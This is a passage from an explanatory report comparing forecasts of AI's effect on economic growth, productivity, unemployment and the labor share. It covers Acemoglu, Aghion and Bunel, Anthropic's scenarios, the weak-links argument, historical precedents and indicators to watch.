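Law is only one of the factors that could speed or slow AI's adoption, and forecasters disagree about the others too. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Each forecast depends on a guess about complements, which the forecaster often doesn't state.

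### One formula, two answers

In 2024 Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity by multiplying four numbers. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a result ten times as large. The comparison in the table comes from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
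| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Complements matter most in the second row, because automating a task is worthwhile only if the firm can afford the software and reorganization that go with it. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's 23 percent in that row, their estimated gain would have been 3.1 percent, still almost five times his, so they disagree with him more about what AI can do than about how readily firms will use it.

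### Anthropic's three scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) add unemployment to a similar model. They stress that the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities. Without AI, the American economy in the model would grow by 2 percent a year, with 3.8 percent unemployment.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
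|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

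The second row again reflects complements. By the simple formula, total factor productivity rises by about 14 percent over six years in the extreme scenario, but it would rise by about 5 percent with the modest scenario's rate of use and everything else unchanged. So even very capable AI would add much less to productivity if firms were slow to use it. But Korinek and colleagues assume the rate of use, so their model can't show which institutions would raise it.

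In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Total pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 31 percent lower, and total pay in all other jobs is higher by nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the office workers' loss would cost about 9 percent of GDP a year, about what the government spends on Social Security and Medicare together. They note that no government has ever made transfers that large in response to a new technology. Jack Clark of Anthropic told NPR that growth this fast would give governments options "unimaginable today" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026). The money for such transfers would exist, but the model leaves out the politics of sharing it, catastrophic accidents and financial crises.

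### Developers and their critics

People who build AI often expect growth near the top of this range. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more. According to *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (EconoTimes, 2026), Clark has argued that American GDP could reach that level under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish.

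Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two of the three determinists who wrote for Mechanize, explain the reasoning behind such numbers. If AI can replace human workers broadly, the workforce can grow as fast as companies can build computers, and the added output pays for more computers. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth ten times as fast as today's. In a model by the research group Epoch AI, described in *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks.

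Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are improving explosively but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. Even that would be remarkable, since growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles an economy in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 percent would multiply it by ten. They argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

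- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

If each of these had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 17 percent. The true figure could be well above that, because they probably aren't independent. AI that could automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere. Moll has bet that American output per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a year, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP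 Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). At those odds, betting on such a year makes sense only for someone who thinks its chance is above 20 percent.

Moll and Imas suspect that AI developers generalize from their own surroundings. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, is consistent with this. It found that 59 percent of the company's staff said AI cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use AI at work. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Software firms already have many of AI's complements, so their staff may be right about their own jobs but wrong about hospitals. It is also possible that workers elsewhere will have the same experience later.

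### What surveys find

The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was economic growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical official and private forecasts.

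The economists gave a 14 percent chance to very rapid progress in AI by 2030. If that happened, they still expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, with 55 percent of adults in the labor force and the richest tenth holding 80 percent of wealth (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, 2026). The institute's analysts attributed the modest growth mainly to the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity and to shortages of energy, chips and data centers. The economists also thought that retraining would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in the rapid scenario and bring about 2.8 million more people into the labor force, so they saw it as both a complement to AI and a safeguard.

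The survey closed before most of this year's AI results in mathematics, so some respondents might give higher numbers now. Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults about factors that affect growth, such as what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and put the answers into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent by 2030, about twice what the public predicted when asked about growth directly. Either people don't work out what their beliefs imply, or the model overstates how easily AI's abilities raise output.

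The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as "transformative but normal" in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They give no growth figure, but they expect AI to spread over decades because there are limits to how fast people and organizations can change. Of these views, theirs relies most on complements.

### Weak links

Charles Jones co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, but he has also made the best-known argument for slow growth. In a draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation will make output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would be without it. They expect growth to be held back by "weak links", the tasks that people still do slowly after machines have taken over the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many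 transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 between code and human review. If AI made half of all work free and unlimited while people did the other half as before, output would be multiplied by 2 to the power of e/(1 − e), where e is the elasticity.

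| Elasticity | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1,500% |

The table's first row matches an illustration by Jones, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), in which AI replaces all cognitive labor. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. Much of the disagreement about growth therefore stems from a number that economists have not measured well. The table also holds human work fixed, and output would rise further if people moved into the remaining tasks.

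Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer need human labor, and recommends watching for general-purpose robots instead. This is a fair point about the long run, but it matters less before 2030, unless robots improve much faster than Korinek and colleagues assume by leaving them out of their model.

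### What history can support

In 1999 David and Wright noticed that computers had spread through American business equipment at almost exactly the rate at which individually driven machines had spread through factories between 1899 and 1914. They warned against using the earlier pattern to predict how computers would spread from then on, because the match was probably a coincidence and the path ahead depended on private and public decisions that "still lie before us in time". They thought history justified saying that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that productivity had to surge.

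Someone who used electrification to forecast the effects of computers would have correctly predicted a surge in productivity growth but overestimated its length by decades. David and Wright credited electrification with helping to start an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. In the computer era, total factor productivity grew fast only from 1996 to 2004.

The timing and size of AI's forecast effects also depend on which precedent the forecaster picks. American factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, while shipping containers went from carrying 20 percent of suitable British cargo to 80 percent in six years. Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula and also compared AI with past technological revolutions. The comparison gives 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, and a different set of revolutions would give a different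 answer. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb's effect on productivity growth faded once everyone had one. A dynamo leads to further inventions and a microscope makes research more productive, so their effects last longer.

Even the broadest precedents support different forecasts. American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electricity, cars and computers, which suggests that AI won't change it much either. But Erdil and Besiroglu point to the Industrial Revolution, when world growth sped up about tenfold.

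Conditional forecasts are more reliable than unconditional ones. Factory owners who added motors to an old layout gained little, and hospitals without skilled technology workers nearby gained little from electronic records. It is therefore reasonable to predict that most firms that add AI without changing how they work will gain less than firms that reorganize. This prediction does not include a date, and it could be wrong if AI works differently from earlier technologies.

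### How AI may differ

Unlike the electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, AI can write software, draft procedures and plan work, so it may supply some of its own complements. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed most of the code that AI had helped write, and the share of changes that developers reversed did not rise. AI Frontiers suggests that AI could also speed up its own approval by handling compliance paperwork.

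In Pakistan's soccer-ball factories, most firms left a free and better die unused because their cutters would have lost pay. An AI system that designed a better way of working would face the same problem. It can cheaply produce complements made of information, such as code or instructions, but a new pay agreement needs people's consent and a new hospital wing needs builders. Software should therefore be the first field to depart from the historical pattern, though even there the number of releases rose far less than the amount of code.

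AI also spreads over networks that already exist. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of American factory power sixteen years after manufacturers first used them. By late 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers, according to Census figures that Korinek and colleagues use. But Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 people were using AI for only about a tenth of the work it could affect. AI also needs new networks, including power stations and data centers. And Britain's factories caught up with America's in electrification without matching their productivity growth, so fast adoption does not guarantee large gains.

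AI may replace the people whose skills complemented earlier technologies, and this difference is the hardest to judge. Employers in the 1920s wanted high-school graduates because they could learn the new routines. If AI can also learn new routines, one of history's most consistent lessons, that more schooling raises the payoff from a new technology, may not apply. In the extreme scenario, people create no new tasks for office workers. Employment among young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI has already fallen behind that of their peers.

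That scenario still includes work that only people can do. In it, pay outside office occupations rises by a third, because more output requires more builders and nurses' aides, who become scarce. Someone must also check AI's work and take responsibility for it, as Frey stresses, although AI is taking over part of the checking. If this difference turns out to be large, growth would probably be faster and harm greater, so it supports neither optimism nor pessimism overall.

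### An example with separate forecasts

Suppose AI adds 1.0 percentage point to annual growth if firms reorganize around it and 0.3 if they do not. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of reorganization would expect a gain of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.72 points. At a 90 percent chance, the expected gain is 0.93 points. In this example, the actual gain will be either 1.0 or 0.3 points, so a government that plans for 0.72 will be wrong in both cases.

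Forecasts should estimate harm separately. Suppose the number of workers per thousand who suffer a lasting loss of pay depends on whether good safeguards, such as retraining and income support, are in place.

| | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Firms reorganize | 4 | 20 |
| Firms don't reorganize | 2 | 6 |

If the chance of safeguards is independent of the chance of reorganization, the forecasts are as follows.

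| Chance of reorganization | Chance of safeguards | Expected extra growth | Expected losers per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.72 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.93 | 11.2 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.72 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.93 | 5.3 |

A higher chance of reorganization raises both growth and harm, while a higher chance of safeguards reduces harm without changing growth. The second and fourth rows have the same growth forecast, although the second has twice as many losers.

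The chance that firms reorganize and the chance of safeguards may be linked. Suppose firms have a 60 percent chance of reorganizing, and the chance of safeguards is 70 percent if they do and 20 percent if they don't, perhaps because visible job losses push legislators to act. The overall chance of safeguards is still 50 percent, but expected losers fall from 8.8 to 7.4 per thousand. If the chance of safeguards is instead 30 percent with reorganization and 80 percent without it, expected losers rise to 10.2 per thousand.

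Safeguards may also affect growth, which the example leaves out. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation could shrink the consumer market that makes new AI worth developing. If so, income support might help sustain growth. Better defenses against cyberattacks would do the same, since Moll and Imas list such attacks among the threats to fast growth.

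### Signs that should change a forecast

Several published statistics would help to show which path the economy is on. AI Frontiers proposes the first three below.

| What to watch | Slower path | Faster path |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in health care and other regulated work | It levels off early | It keeps spreading beyond technology and finance |
| Pay gaps between occupations | Pay falls only in jobs with easily checked output, such as copywriting | Gaps shrink across many occupations, faster than retraining could explain |
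| Scientific discoveries | They rise with the number of researchers | They rise with spending on computing |
| Finished software | It keeps lagging far behind code | It catches up |
| Growth of total factor productivity | About 1.2% a year by 2030 (modest scenario) | 2.3% or more (substantial scenario) |

In May, AI Frontiers judged that its evidence favored the skeptics, partly because science had not accelerated. Mathematics has since accelerated sharply without a matching rise in the number of mathematicians. Forecasters should therefore give somewhat more weight to the faster path, at least for research that needs no laboratory, but they should change their growth forecasts less. Korinek and colleagues find that faster discovery adds less than 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because most research still needs physical work, though they think this estimate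 is probably too low.

Anton Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI is improving and spreading. But almost all of the divergence between the model's scenarios comes after 2027, so weak figures in 2027 would not rule out the faster scenarios.

GDP is a poor early measure of AI's economic effects. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), it can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts spending on data centers, and understate the benefits that spread to other firms. A crash in AI spending could make AI look less useful than it is. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists consider such a crash the most likely cause of the next recession, which they most commonly expect in 2029 or later. Investors could lose heavily while firms kept learning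 to use AI, much as British railways paid their owners poorly but served passengers and shippers well.

Harm has to be tracked with separate indicators. One is unemployment among office workers, which was 2.9 percent in normal times and reaches 4.5 percent by 2030 in the substantial scenario. Hiring of people under 25 may fall earlier, since employers tend to stop recruiting before they lay anyone off. For accidents and misuse, the best indicator would be the number of incidents relative to how much AI is used, which no government yet publishes.
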